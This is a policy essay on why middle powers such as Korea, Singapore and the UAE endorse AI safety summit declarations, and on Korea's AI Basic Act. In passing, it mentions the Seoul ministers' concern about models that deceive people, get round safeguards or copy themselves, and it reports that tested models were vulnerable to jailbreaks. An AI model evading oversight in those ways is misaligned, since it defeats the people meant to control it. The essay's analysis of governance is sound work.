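# Why middle powers sign AI safety commitments, and what the commitments have changed

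## What was signed, and how to tell whether it mattered

Since November 2023 governments have held international summits on artificial intelligence, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each summit produced a declaration on how countries should handle the technology. Companies added pledges about their own models, and several governments founded public institutes to test advanced AI. These declarations, pledges and institutes are usually called AI safety commitments. They originally focused on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers in the United States and China build most of these models.

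Most of the countries that endorsed the declarations do not build the most capable AI systems. Korea, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, India and Australia each signed at least two summit texts, although none of the six hosts a developer of such systems. The signatures alone do not show why these countries signed, or whether signing changed how anyone tested, released, restricted or reported on an AI model. Signing a non-binding text requires little of a government, and the countries that behave well afterwards might have done so anyway.

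### A disputed label

An AI middle power is a country or bloc that hosts no developer of the most capable models but has enough money, market or diplomatic weight to affect how people use and govern AI. This definition is close to the one in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the rules such countries have written. According to the survey, each of them must govern models made elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax".

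Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define it by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, or how a country describes itself. Writers on AI have narrowed the term. The analyst Anton Leicht used it for the "most advanced economies" outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object to using wealth as the test. They argue that it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and overlook Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

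Their own test is whether a developer headquartered in the country has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the threshold in a Californian law, according to published estimates as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada come close, since Mistral AI, a French company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, both train general-purpose models, but the estimates put both below the threshold. Because the threshold is fixed while the frontier advances, a company could cross it and still be well behind the leaders. Its home country would then no longer count as a middle power, even though it had gained none of the control over frontier models that the distinction is meant to capture.

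The label also covers countries with little else in common, so a motive that explains one country's signature may not explain another's. The Gulf states can finance very large data centres, India has an enormous market, and Singapore's strength is more diplomatic. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh credits Singapore with bridging Western and Eastern powers on cybersecurity and thinks it might do the same for AI.

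### Declarations, pledges and institutes

Governments endorse summit declarations, but no court enforces them. The Bletchley text has no signatures in the ordinary sense and ends with a list of the countries represented. The European Union's paperwork for Paris shows how easily governments can endorse such a text. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) classifies the Paris statement as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. The written procedure opened on 5 February 2025 and closed the following evening, four days before the summit began, with every delegation in favour.

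A company's pledge differs from a government's because the company controls the model. The main company pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024. While a government has no equivalent way to break a promise to cooperate, a company that promises to test a model before release breaks that promise if it releases the model untested, and outsiders have some chance of detecting this.

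Founding an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, costs more than signing a commitment because it requires a budget and staff, but it does not guarantee that the institute has power. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticised the UK's institute in May 2024 because, under a voluntary regime, it could examine a model only if the company agreed. Evaluators also told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current testing practice suited companies better than it suited regulators or the public. An institute with no models to test may still produce useful science, but it will not affect whether a model is released.

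All of these are soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that although companies and civil society groups attend the meetings in large numbers, states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text contains and how to implement it. This is persuasive about negotiation but less so about the implementation of commitments on frontier models, because the people who could carry out the promise mostly work for companies in two countries, and the government making it is in another.

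### Four texts and what they ask

At Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November 2023, governments agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control. Their commitments were milder than this warning. The strongest operative phrase in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is "we resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation". The countries then agree to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies across our countries". The declaration qualifies its terms with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. It places the heaviest responsibility on developers, whom the governments encourage to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. A country without such developers could honour nearly everything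 in the declaration by attending the next meeting and publishing a policy on AI risk.

The declaration contains no commitment to test advanced models before release, though early readers sometimes thought it did. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, praised a joint commitment by 28 governments and leading companies to put these models through safety tests before release, and named India and Indonesia among the governments that had signed it. Testing was the subject of a separate, smaller session on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies. Korea, Singapore and Australia took part, but India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and China did not.

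Six months later Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit, which produced separate texts for leaders and for ministers. The leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024, is available in full in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In it, leaders support one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and "strive to promote cooperation on safety research", which is the declaration's strongest phrase on safety. They only "note" the company pledge. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they add that they "intend to coordinate" their scientific work and report progress, and they declare an ambition to form an international network of institutes. The verbs are weak, but the request is more specific than anything at Bletchley, and a signatory that had no institute two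 years later would appear to be acting inconsistently with the text it signed.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May has the most detailed safety content of the four texts. Ministers named two kinds of severe risk: a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. Their strongest operative phrase is "We recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks". They came closer than any of the other texts to a promise with a deadline when they planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

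In their statement, the ministers say "we are committed" four times: twice about access to resources for innovation, once about education, and once about supporting advances in AI. In the section on safety, they instead use the verbs recognise, encourage, affirm and plan. One of the main safety clauses also applies to few models in a middle power, because it concerns outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions".

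The subject changed at the Paris summit in February 2025, which France and India chaired together. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in the RUSI commentary that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". He had expected the organisers to respect the earlier agenda, so his disappointment colours the description, but the wording of the final statement supports it. In the English version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, the signatories list six priorities, including wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration, and sustainability. They want AI to be safe, as well as open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, secure and trustworthy. The statement's strongest phrase on risk is "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". It never uses the words "frontier" or "catastrophic", and it contains no threshold of the kind the ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose.

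The statement does record some practical steps on other subjects, including an observatory on AI's energy use and a platform for public-interest AI. A footnote in the French presidency's version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), names the platform's nine founding members. Of the six countries, only India is a founding member. Another footnote limits the whole statement to civilian uses of AI.

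### Who signed, and who stayed out

The official lists give the following record for the six countries.

| Country | Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Seoul Declaration (May 2024) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Paris statement (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
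| UAE | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No | Yes | No |

India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia probably have blanks in the Seoul Declaration column because they were not offered the text, not because they refused it. The ten countries on the declaration are exactly the ten that had attended the testing session at Bletchley, and the European Union was also present both times. An inner group had formed in 2023, and the leaders' text in Seoul seems to have gone to its members. The next day, India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia all joined the ministers' statement, whose safety language is stronger. Anyone using signatures to measure a country's enthusiasm has to consider which texts it had the chance to sign.

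Saudi Arabia's absence from the Paris list is harder to explain. Its foreign ministry announced that the foreign minister had led the delegation to the opening, accompanied by the head of the kingdom's data and AI authority, but the country appears on neither the Canadian nor the French copy of the list. It may have objected to something, waited for Washington, or not completed the formalities.

China endorsed the Bletchley declaration, appears on none of the Seoul texts, and signed in Paris. The United States and the UK endorsed every text until Paris, where they declined to sign. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, six are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the United States. Paris still had the longest list, with 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Press and think-tank accounts, including CSIS's *France's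 AI Action Summit*, put the total at 61. More countries signed as the texts required less, which is roughly what one would expect if these requirements affect whether countries sign. But the Paris summit also invited far more countries, so its list is not directly comparable with Bletchley's.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 continued the turn away from frontier risk, with India as host.

### Prestige, access and concern

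A government that signs for prestige wants to be included in the talks and seen with influential people. We would expect it to sign every text on offer with little regard for the content, send senior officials, and perhaps volunteer to host. After the signing, we would expect small budgets for carrying out the commitments and few results.

Access means being able to get advanced chips, frontier models, and markets or investment for the country's own companies. If a government signs for this reason, it should sign when a deal is pending and heed whoever controls that access, which for advanced chips is mostly the United States. It should lose interest once the deal is done or the supplier stops caring about safety language.

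A government concerned about risk would probably make sacrifices that nobody demanded. For example, it might fund a testing team before any partner asks for one, hold back a domestic company's model, publish an unflattering test result, or continue the work after the summits have moved to other subjects. It might also refuse to sign a text it considers too weak.

Paris offers a partial test because the United States, the main supplier of chips and models, refused to sign this time. Five of the six countries signed anyway. If they had been signing mainly to please Washington, some would probably have hesitated, and only Saudi Arabia's absence could reflect that. But the evidence is thin, because the text was harmless, nobody is known to have threatened a signatory, and governments had decided before the American position was public. The EU's members had voted by 6 February, and Vice President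 JD Vance gave his speech against "excessive regulation" on the 11th.

Countries can also seek access through governments other than Washington. *UAE, French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025), a notice dated 7 February on UAE president Mohamed bin Zayed's website, reports that he and Emmanuel Macron witnessed the signing of a UAE-France framework for cooperation in AI. Four days later the UAE endorsed the statement that Macron was sponsoring. The timing is consistent with the access motive, but also with politeness towards a host or a habit of signing whatever is available, since the UAE had already endorsed Bletchley and the Seoul ministers' text. One coincidence of dates cannot distinguish these explanations. It would be better evidence if signatures repeatedly followed deals and stopped when there were none.

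Publicity also offers weak evidence of whether a government signed for prestige. Australia publicized its signature in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. Aletihad's *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), a report from the UAE's state news agency, names China, France and India as signatories but doesn't mention the UAE. A government that wanted credit for signing would presumably have made sure the story named it, but this is only one news item.

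The reasons governments give for signing are poor evidence of their motives, because a government moved by any of the three motives would give the same reason. A government that endorsed a declaration on catastrophic risk to improve its chances of buying chips would not say so. Officials can also take their wording from existing texts. Natorski finds the same pairing of opportunity and risk across documents from the United Nations, the AI summits and other forums, so a speech that balances "transformative potential" against "significant risks" shows that the speaker knows the standard language, but little about what the speaker's government fears.

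The British refusal in Paris shows how hard it is to infer a government's motives, even in a country with a free press and a large AI policy staff. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported a government spokesman's explanation that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Taken at face value, this suggests a worried government that wanted a stronger text, but a government that preferred not to be seen disagreeing with Washington might say the same. The spokesman also said, in a remark carried by Aletihad, that Britain would only "sign up to initiatives that we judge to be in our national interest", which is consistent with either motive.

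A government's motive for signing doesn't determine what the commitment changes. A government may sign for publicity and then have to set up an institute to keep its place in the group. Another may be sincerely worried but change nothing, because the models it worries about come from abroad.

### Screening and constraining

If countries that signed a declaration later test AI models more often than countries that did not, the declaration may not be the cause. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether similar differences show that treaties change behavior, and the same argument applies to AI declarations.

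*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) argues that most international agreements are shallow. It was a reply to scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little because states generally keep their agreements. An agreement's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a treaty forbids what no state intended to do, compliance will be perfect but the treaty will have achieved nothing. Deep agreements need enforcement because they create a temptation to cheat. By this measure, Bletchley and Paris are very shallow for a middle power. The ministers' statement in Seoul is a little deeper, at least for a country whose own companies build large models.

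Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) made the best-known case that signing an agreement can constrain a government. Simmons studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which a country promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Countries that had accepted the article imposed such restrictions less often than others, even after Simmons allowed for their economic circumstances. Simmons proposed that reputation explains the difference, because investors and other governments notice when a government breaks a public legal promise, which makes breaking it more damaging.

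Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked at the same article and suspected that the causation ran the other way. The Fund encouraged countries to accept the obligation once they could manage without restrictions, so the countries that accepted were already willing and able to comply. Some of what made them willing, such as political resolve, does not appear in economic data. Using a statistical model that tried to allow for these unobserved differences, von Stein found that the commitment itself did little to constrain countries. A treaty screens when it sorts the willing from the unwilling, and constrains when it changes what a signatory does.

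Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accepted that selection was a problem but disputed the estimate, which rested on strong assumptions about the unobserved factors. They used matching, which compares signatories with non-signatories that were similar beforehand, and still found an effect of signing. They also pointed out that, regardless of the statistics, a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint.

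An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. Of 100 countries, 50 are cautious about AI and 50 are indifferent. Eighty percent of the cautious countries and 10 percent of the indifferent ones test advanced models before public agencies use them. A summit then produces a declaration in favour of testing. Forty cautious countries and ten indifferent ones sign it, but no country changes what it does.

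| | Cautious countries that test | Indifferent countries that test | All that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 signatories | 32 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| 50 non-signatories | 8 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 12 of 50 (24%) |

In this example, signatories test at a rate of 66 percent and non-signatories at 24 percent, a gap of 42 points, even though the declaration had no effect. The gap disappears when we compare equally cautious countries, because cautious countries test at 80 percent and indifferent ones at 10 percent, whether or not they signed. With real countries, we can't directly observe how cautious each one is, which is von Stein's point about unobserved differences.

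If five of the indifferent signatories start testing because they signed, and everything else stays the same, 38 of the 50 signatories now test, or 76 percent, and the gap grows to 52 points. The declaration accounts for 10 of those points, and selection still accounts for the other 42. This is the situation Simmons and Hopkins had in mind. A researcher who saw only the 52-point gap could not tell how much of it came from the declaration and how much from selection.

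If anything, the comparison with the Monetary Fund makes the AI declarations look stronger than they are. Article VIII is binding law, the Fund monitors compliance, and a breach is easy to recognise because a country either restricts payments or does not. A summit declaration has none of these features. If von Stein is right that even Article VIII did little by itself, there is not much reason to expect more from a text that asks for cooperation "as appropriate". Even if Simmons is right, the mechanism needs a promise specific enough for others to notice when a government breaks it. The planned proposals on risk thresholds came closest to this. The Paris statement contained none, although its signatories commended the Seoul summit.

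A statistical answer isn't possible because there are so few countries and no group of otherwise identical non-signatories to compare them with. The alternative is to examine what each country or company was doing before it signed, what changed afterwards, and whether anything besides the signature explains the change.

### Five levels of effect

An "effect" can mean anything from a press release to a model being kept off the market. The levels below run from the signature towards deployment practice, which covers who gets a model, when, after which tests and with which safeguards, and what the developer reports afterwards.

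| Level | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature only | A government or company has endorsed a text | Its name on an official list |
| 2. A published document | It has issued a strategy, a guideline or a company safety framework | A dated text that states what the issuer will do |
| 3. A test or institution at work | Someone has examined actual models | Named staff and methods, and results that outsiders can read |
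| 4. A legal duty | A law in force requires a developer or deployer to do something | The provision, who must obey it, and the penalty |
| 5. A release or incident handled differently | A model came out later, with more safeguards, to fewer people or not at all, or an incident led to a report or response that would otherwise not have happened | A decision that someone can trace, with a credible account of the alternative |

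A safety framework (second row) is a company's published policy on which capabilities would be too dangerous and what the company will do if a model reaches them. It is easy to verify that a company has published a framework, but harder to verify that the company follows it. Following it belongs at level 5 only if the framework changed a decision.

The levels in the table also need not be reached in order. A company can delay a model with no law in place, which is level 5 without level 4, and a parliament can pass a duty that no regulator ever enforces. There can also be clear evidence for one level and none for a higher one. In the British institute's first published tests, which Computer Weekly reported in May 2024, all five language models examined were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. This is clearly level 3, but the institute did not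 name the models, so outsiders could not check whether any developer had fixed the weakness or delayed a release because of the finding.

Reaching a level also does not show why a country acted. An institute that opened a month before a country signed was not a result of the commitment, unless the government was preparing for the summit, in which case the commitment may have contributed a good deal. A law that mentions the declaration in its preamble may already have been in draft for years. The most convincing case would be a middle power that had no plan to act, signed, and then imposed a burden on one of its own developers that other governments did not impose on that developer's rivals.

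## Korea: a summit host that passed a law

Korea is a good place to look for evidence that a summit commitment constrained its signatory. The country co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, opened an AI safety institute that November and passed an AI law in December. The law, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It places duties on developers of frontier models, which puts it at level 4 on the scale above. But Korean legislators had been working on such a law since 2020, and the part about frontier models may not yet apply to anyone.

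### Why Korea wanted the summit

Korean officials said openly that they wanted status. The day before the summit, Park Sang-wook, who ran science and technology policy in the presidential office, told reporters that leadership on AI norms would raise Korea's influence and help make it an "AI G3 country", one of the world's top three (The Asia Business Daily, *Presidential Office*). After the leaders' session, the office said that hosting reflected "the country's determination to secure global leadership" (The Asia Business Daily, *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*).

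These statements are better evidence of motive than most, because a government that wanted to look worried about AI would be unlikely to say it was trying to climb a ranking. But they are biased toward national standing, because Park was briefing the Korean press, and that goal is easier to promote at home than preventing a remote catastrophe.

Officials also expressed concern about risks, mostly familiar ones. In the title of a joint newspaper article, President Yoon Suk-yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned of "a race to the bottom" without global standards (The Japan Times, 2024). Yoon gave the other leaders two examples of harm in his speech, a deepening digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes (*Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). He mentioned neither weapons nor models that escape human control, the two severe risks that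 ministers named the next day. His science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said the government could not "ignore our anxiety over associated risks" and also gave deepfakes as an example (Daum, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024).

Korea used its position as host to widen the agenda. Wang Yoon-jong, a deputy national security adviser, said at Park's briefing that the British summit had focused on safety and that Seoul would add innovation and inclusiveness. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* notes that the ministers' statement included Korean ideas about energy-efficient AI chips. Korea has a large chip industry, so this part of the agenda served a commercial interest.

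The top-three goal outlasted both the summit and the president who hosted it. In September 2024 Yoon launched a presidential AI committee with the same goal. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) lists the Seoul Declaration as an achievement, alongside an AI working group and a joint research laboratory with the United States. Under the next government, the committee was renamed the National AI Strategy Committee and kept the goal in its plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). None of the plan's twelve strategic areas, which include computing infrastructure, talent, regulatory reform and defence, has safety in its title.

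Prestige therefore best explains why Korea hosted the summit, and it served an industrial policy that Korea would have pursued anyway. The American partnerships may reflect a wish for access to chips or models, but no official presented the summit as a way to get them.

### An institute that does not regulate

Yoon announced at the summit that Korea would found an AI safety institute. A presidential official told The Asia Business Daily that the idea was part of the AI-Semiconductor Initiative of 9 April 2024, which included AI safety among nine technological tasks for reaching the top three. The official added that the United States, the UK and Japan already had institutes. The summit added a public promise and a year-end deadline to a plan that was a few weeks older. Korea had known since late 2023 that it would host, so the approaching summit may have influenced that plan too.

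The institute opened on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory. It has three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, its goals include helping Korean AI companies make their products safe. Its stated vision is to become a safety hub for the Asia-Pacific region.

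The Korean institute opened with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January and eventually about 30, while the British institute had about 130. These numbers come from The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Institute Director*. Officials had still been working out the funding in May, and the newspaper's reports on the plan and the opening give no total budget. The director, Kim Myung-joo, said only that the following year's budget had money for countering deepfakes, which would pay for safety evaluations on that subject.

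Kim described the institute as "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and promised that it would not obstruct Korean companies expanding abroad. Article 12 of the Act later gave it a legal basis and the tasks of analysing risks, developing evaluation standards and cooperating with foreign institutes. These tasks do not entitle it to see a model before release or to stop the release. ITIF, an American think tank, is generally wary of technology regulation, but its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* recommended amending Article 12 so that the institute could test models already in use and publish its findings.

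The institute has taken part in joint tests with its foreign counterparts, which puts it at level 3. This does not show whether its findings have changed a Korean or foreign release, and neither its remit nor its founding plans provided a way for them to do so.

### What the Act asks of frontier developers

The AI Basic Act is mainly a law for promoting the AI industry. It has 46 articles, including three added by later amendments (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Only six, Articles 31 to 36, contain the main duties for companies. They cover three groups of systems: generative AI, whose output companies must label; "high-impact" AI, used in fields such as health care, lending and recruitment; and "high-performance" AI, the Korean term for frontier models. Article 32 covers the last group.

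A government decree defines which models Article 32 covers. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by a Korean law firm, a model must meet three criteria at once:

- its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in total;
- it applies cutting-edge technology;
- it is likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly.

The first criterion's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations measures the total work of a training run, however long the run takes. Several commentaries, including a detailed one by Andrew Eichen, mistakenly give it as 10<sup>26</sup> operations "per second", a speed no computer comes near.

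A developer whose model meets the criteria must run a risk-management programme throughout the model's life. According to Eichen's account, which draws on the final decree and the ministry's guidelines, the developer looks for dangers using research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then assesses how serious and how likely each risk is, and the developer updates the assessments every quarter. After taking measures against a risk, the developer reassesses it to see whether they worked. The developer must also have a standing team for safety incidents, which include harmful outputs, leaks of personal data and loss of control over the system.

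The developer reports to the ministry on the following timetable.

| What the developer sends | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Documents on risk management and incident response | 3 months after determining that the model meets the criteria |
| An update, if a modification raises the risk or a new risk appears | 1 month |
| First report of a safety incident | 24 hours after learning of it |
| Initial response report | 7 days |
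| Report on how the incident was resolved | 15 days |

The incident rules seem to have become stricter during drafting. The law firm Baker Botts, describing the September 2025 draft, mentioned a report within seven days of a serious incident but no earlier deadline. Eichen warns, however, that the guidelines interpret the law and are not binding, so a company might contest some of these details.

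Under the timetable, a company can launch a model without waiting for approval and send in its documents afterwards. This is weaker than a duty to test before release, but it would give the ministry information that it could not demand under the Bletchley or Seoul texts.

The Act also applies to foreign companies whose systems affect people in Korea. Under Article 36, a company with no Korean address must appoint a local representative if it meets any of three conditions: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in Korea over three months. A company that the ministry has fined for defying an order must also appoint one. The representative submits the frontier-safety results and deals with the ministry on the company's behalf. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google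 Must Appoint Local Representatives* named the two companies most obviously affected. This requirement may be the most useful clause in the Act for a country whose people mostly use frontier models made abroad, because it gives the ministry a local contact for each company.

### Penalties and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), or 0.003 percent of the revenue at which a foreign company must appoint a representative. A company can be fined for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative, or ignoring a corrective order. A company that breaks the safety duties in Article 32 first receives an order, and the ministry can fine it only if it disobeys.

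The law firm Cooley points out that the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. Losing the Korean market for a month would cost a large developer far more than the fine.

The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will not normally investigate or fine companies. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters, lists the exceptions as cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Lawyers differ on whether the grace period covers corrective orders. Eichen says the ministry can still issue them, while Shin & Kim count them among the measures on hold. Both may be right, since the power remains in the statute and the ministry has only said how it intends to act.

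### How far below the threshold Korean models fall

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per active parameter per token of training text. A token is a word or part of a word, and the active parameters are those the model uses on a given token. Two of these operations process the token, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters.

SK Telecom's technical report on A.X K1, a model from January 2026, supplies the figures. A.X K1 was the largest model in the first round of a state programme to build Korean alternatives to foreign AI. It has 519 billion parameters, of which about 33 billion are active at a time, and it learned from about 10 trillion tokens. The calculation is:

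6 × (33 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (10 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This is about one-fiftieth of the threshold. With the same number of active parameters, SK Telecom would have needed about 500 trillion tokens to reach it. The rule is rough, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion. Even if all 519 billion parameters had been active for every token, the total would have been about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, less than a third of the threshold.

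Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) reports that four newer models from the programme's teams, all from the first half of 2026, appear on the American research institute Epoch AI's list of notable models. A model can be on that list without being near the threshold, and any successor to A.X K1 would need fifty times as much compute to cross it.

Schwab and colleagues use the same figure as the Korean threshold to decide which countries are middle powers. As long as Korea counts as a middle power by that test, Article 32 cannot cover a model that a Korean company trained from scratch. The article could still apply to a Korean company that substantially modifies someone else's frontier model, for instance through fine-tuning that changes the model's risks.

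When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model, foreign or Korean, met the criteria, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Officials had said the same four months earlier, but expected such models soon. Published estimates of the kind that Schwab and colleagues used place American developers above 10<sup>26</sup>, so the government's belief is hard to accept on compute alone. It may have been relying on the other two criteria, which are vaguer, or on the fact that leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. The ministry had named no covered model by January 2026. Lee (2026), writing in July in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, also names none and complains that the standard for high-performance AI is still unclear.

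### Whether the summit caused the law

Korean legislators were considering an AI law years before the summit. The first bill dates from July 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. On 16 April 2024, five weeks before the summit, the science ministry convened experts to go through the EU's AI Act and urged the National Assembly to pass the pending Korean bill, according to the same newspaper's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*. The Assembly had not passed it by the time Korea hosted the summit.

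The bills' dates suggest a different order of events. The Act merged 19 bills, all introduced by members of the 22nd Assembly, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). That Assembly's term began on 30 May 2024, eight days after the summit ended, so all 19 were formally introduced after the Seoul Declaration. These dates are weak evidence, though, because unfinished bills in Korea lapse at the end of a term and members routinely reintroduce them.

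Opposition members sponsored 12 of the 19 bills, Yoon's party sponsored five, and the two sides shared the remaining two. The Assembly passed the merged Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after it had impeached Yoon. The legislators evidently wanted the law for their own reasons, not to honour his summit.

The safety clauses have different origins, and Article 12, on the safety institute, is the one most plausibly traced to the summit. Yoon announced the institute there, and the Korea AI Safety Institute's recruitment page, *AISI Career*, describes its work as "in line with the Seoul Declaration". But the institute had already been open for a month when the Act passed, so the clause only confirmed it in law.

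It is harder to tell whether Article 32 came from the Seoul summit. Its threshold is set in the decree, not the Act, and The Asia Business Daily traces the number to an American national security memorandum. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure in October 2023, even before the Bletchley summit. The Korean threshold is a number of computing operations, whereas the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul concerned what a model can do. The Korean rule's list of safety incidents includes loss of control, which recalls the ministers' statement, but the same concern appears in many other documents. Only a clause-by-clause comparison with the lapsed bills would show whether the duty itself is older than the summit.

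The summit may still have hastened the law. Failing to legislate at home was awkward for a summit host, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada said at the time that the failure cast doubt on Yoon's top-three ambition. If so, this was the reputational pressure Simmons described, although it pushed Korea towards something it already meant to do.

### Too weak and too heavy

Some critics say the Act is too weak, and others say it is too strict. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, made the sharpest case that it is too weak in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an article on the draft decree of September 2025. He argued that the government had neutralised its own law by postponing the fines and narrowing the scope, and quoted the ministry's description of the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". He also noted that the frontier threshold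 is ten times the EU's, and that the ministry had declined to add any new uses to the high-impact list.

Most of this remained in the final decree, and Min's argument about penalties is strong. Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> would cover more foreign models, but A.X K1 would still be below it by a factor of five. His complaint that the rule on representatives exempts all but the largest companies is less convincing, because AI revenue of less than $7 million is enough to trigger it.

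Civil society groups object instead that the Act protects people who use AI but not the people they use it against. Lee gives the example of Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, which in January 2026 was turning ordinary photographs into sexual images. The Act would require only a label on such images, with a small fine for leaving it off. A separate Korean law on sexual violence punishes making them with up to five years in prison.

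Companies complain about paperwork and uncertainty. In December 2025, Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups, and 98 percent said they were not ready to comply. One legislator proposed postponing the Act until 2029. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that companies were still objecting to the unclear test for high-impact AI six months after the Act took effect. ITIF would drop the compute threshold because it thinks compute predicts risk poorly. It has a point, since a smaller model can be dangerous and a larger one harmless. But compute is one of the few things a developer can measure before a model exists, and the threshold applies to almost no developers, so it can hardly be what burdens start-ups.

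The two camps are mostly talking about different articles of the law. Start-ups worry about the labelling and high-impact rules, while Min's charge best fits the frontier rules and the fines. The government said in January that no service in Korea yet qualified as high-impact, though highly automated cars might later. By the government's account, only the labelling rules, out of the three sets, had anything to regulate on the first day.

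Officials defend this as deliberate. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that the Act "passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going", and that it aimed to let people use AI with trust. The ministry also resisted some industry pressure in December 2025, when it rejected calls to suspend the obligations themselves and kept the decree largely as drafted, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The argument for starting small is reasonable for a country that mostly regulates models developed elsewhere. A ministry with two or three years of safety reports will know better what to demand than one that starts with heavy penalties and no experience.

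That argument depends on reports being submitted, and none will be if the law covers no models. Officials overstated the importance of the frontier rules when they called them a world first. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and include safety duties above a lower compute threshold than Korea's.

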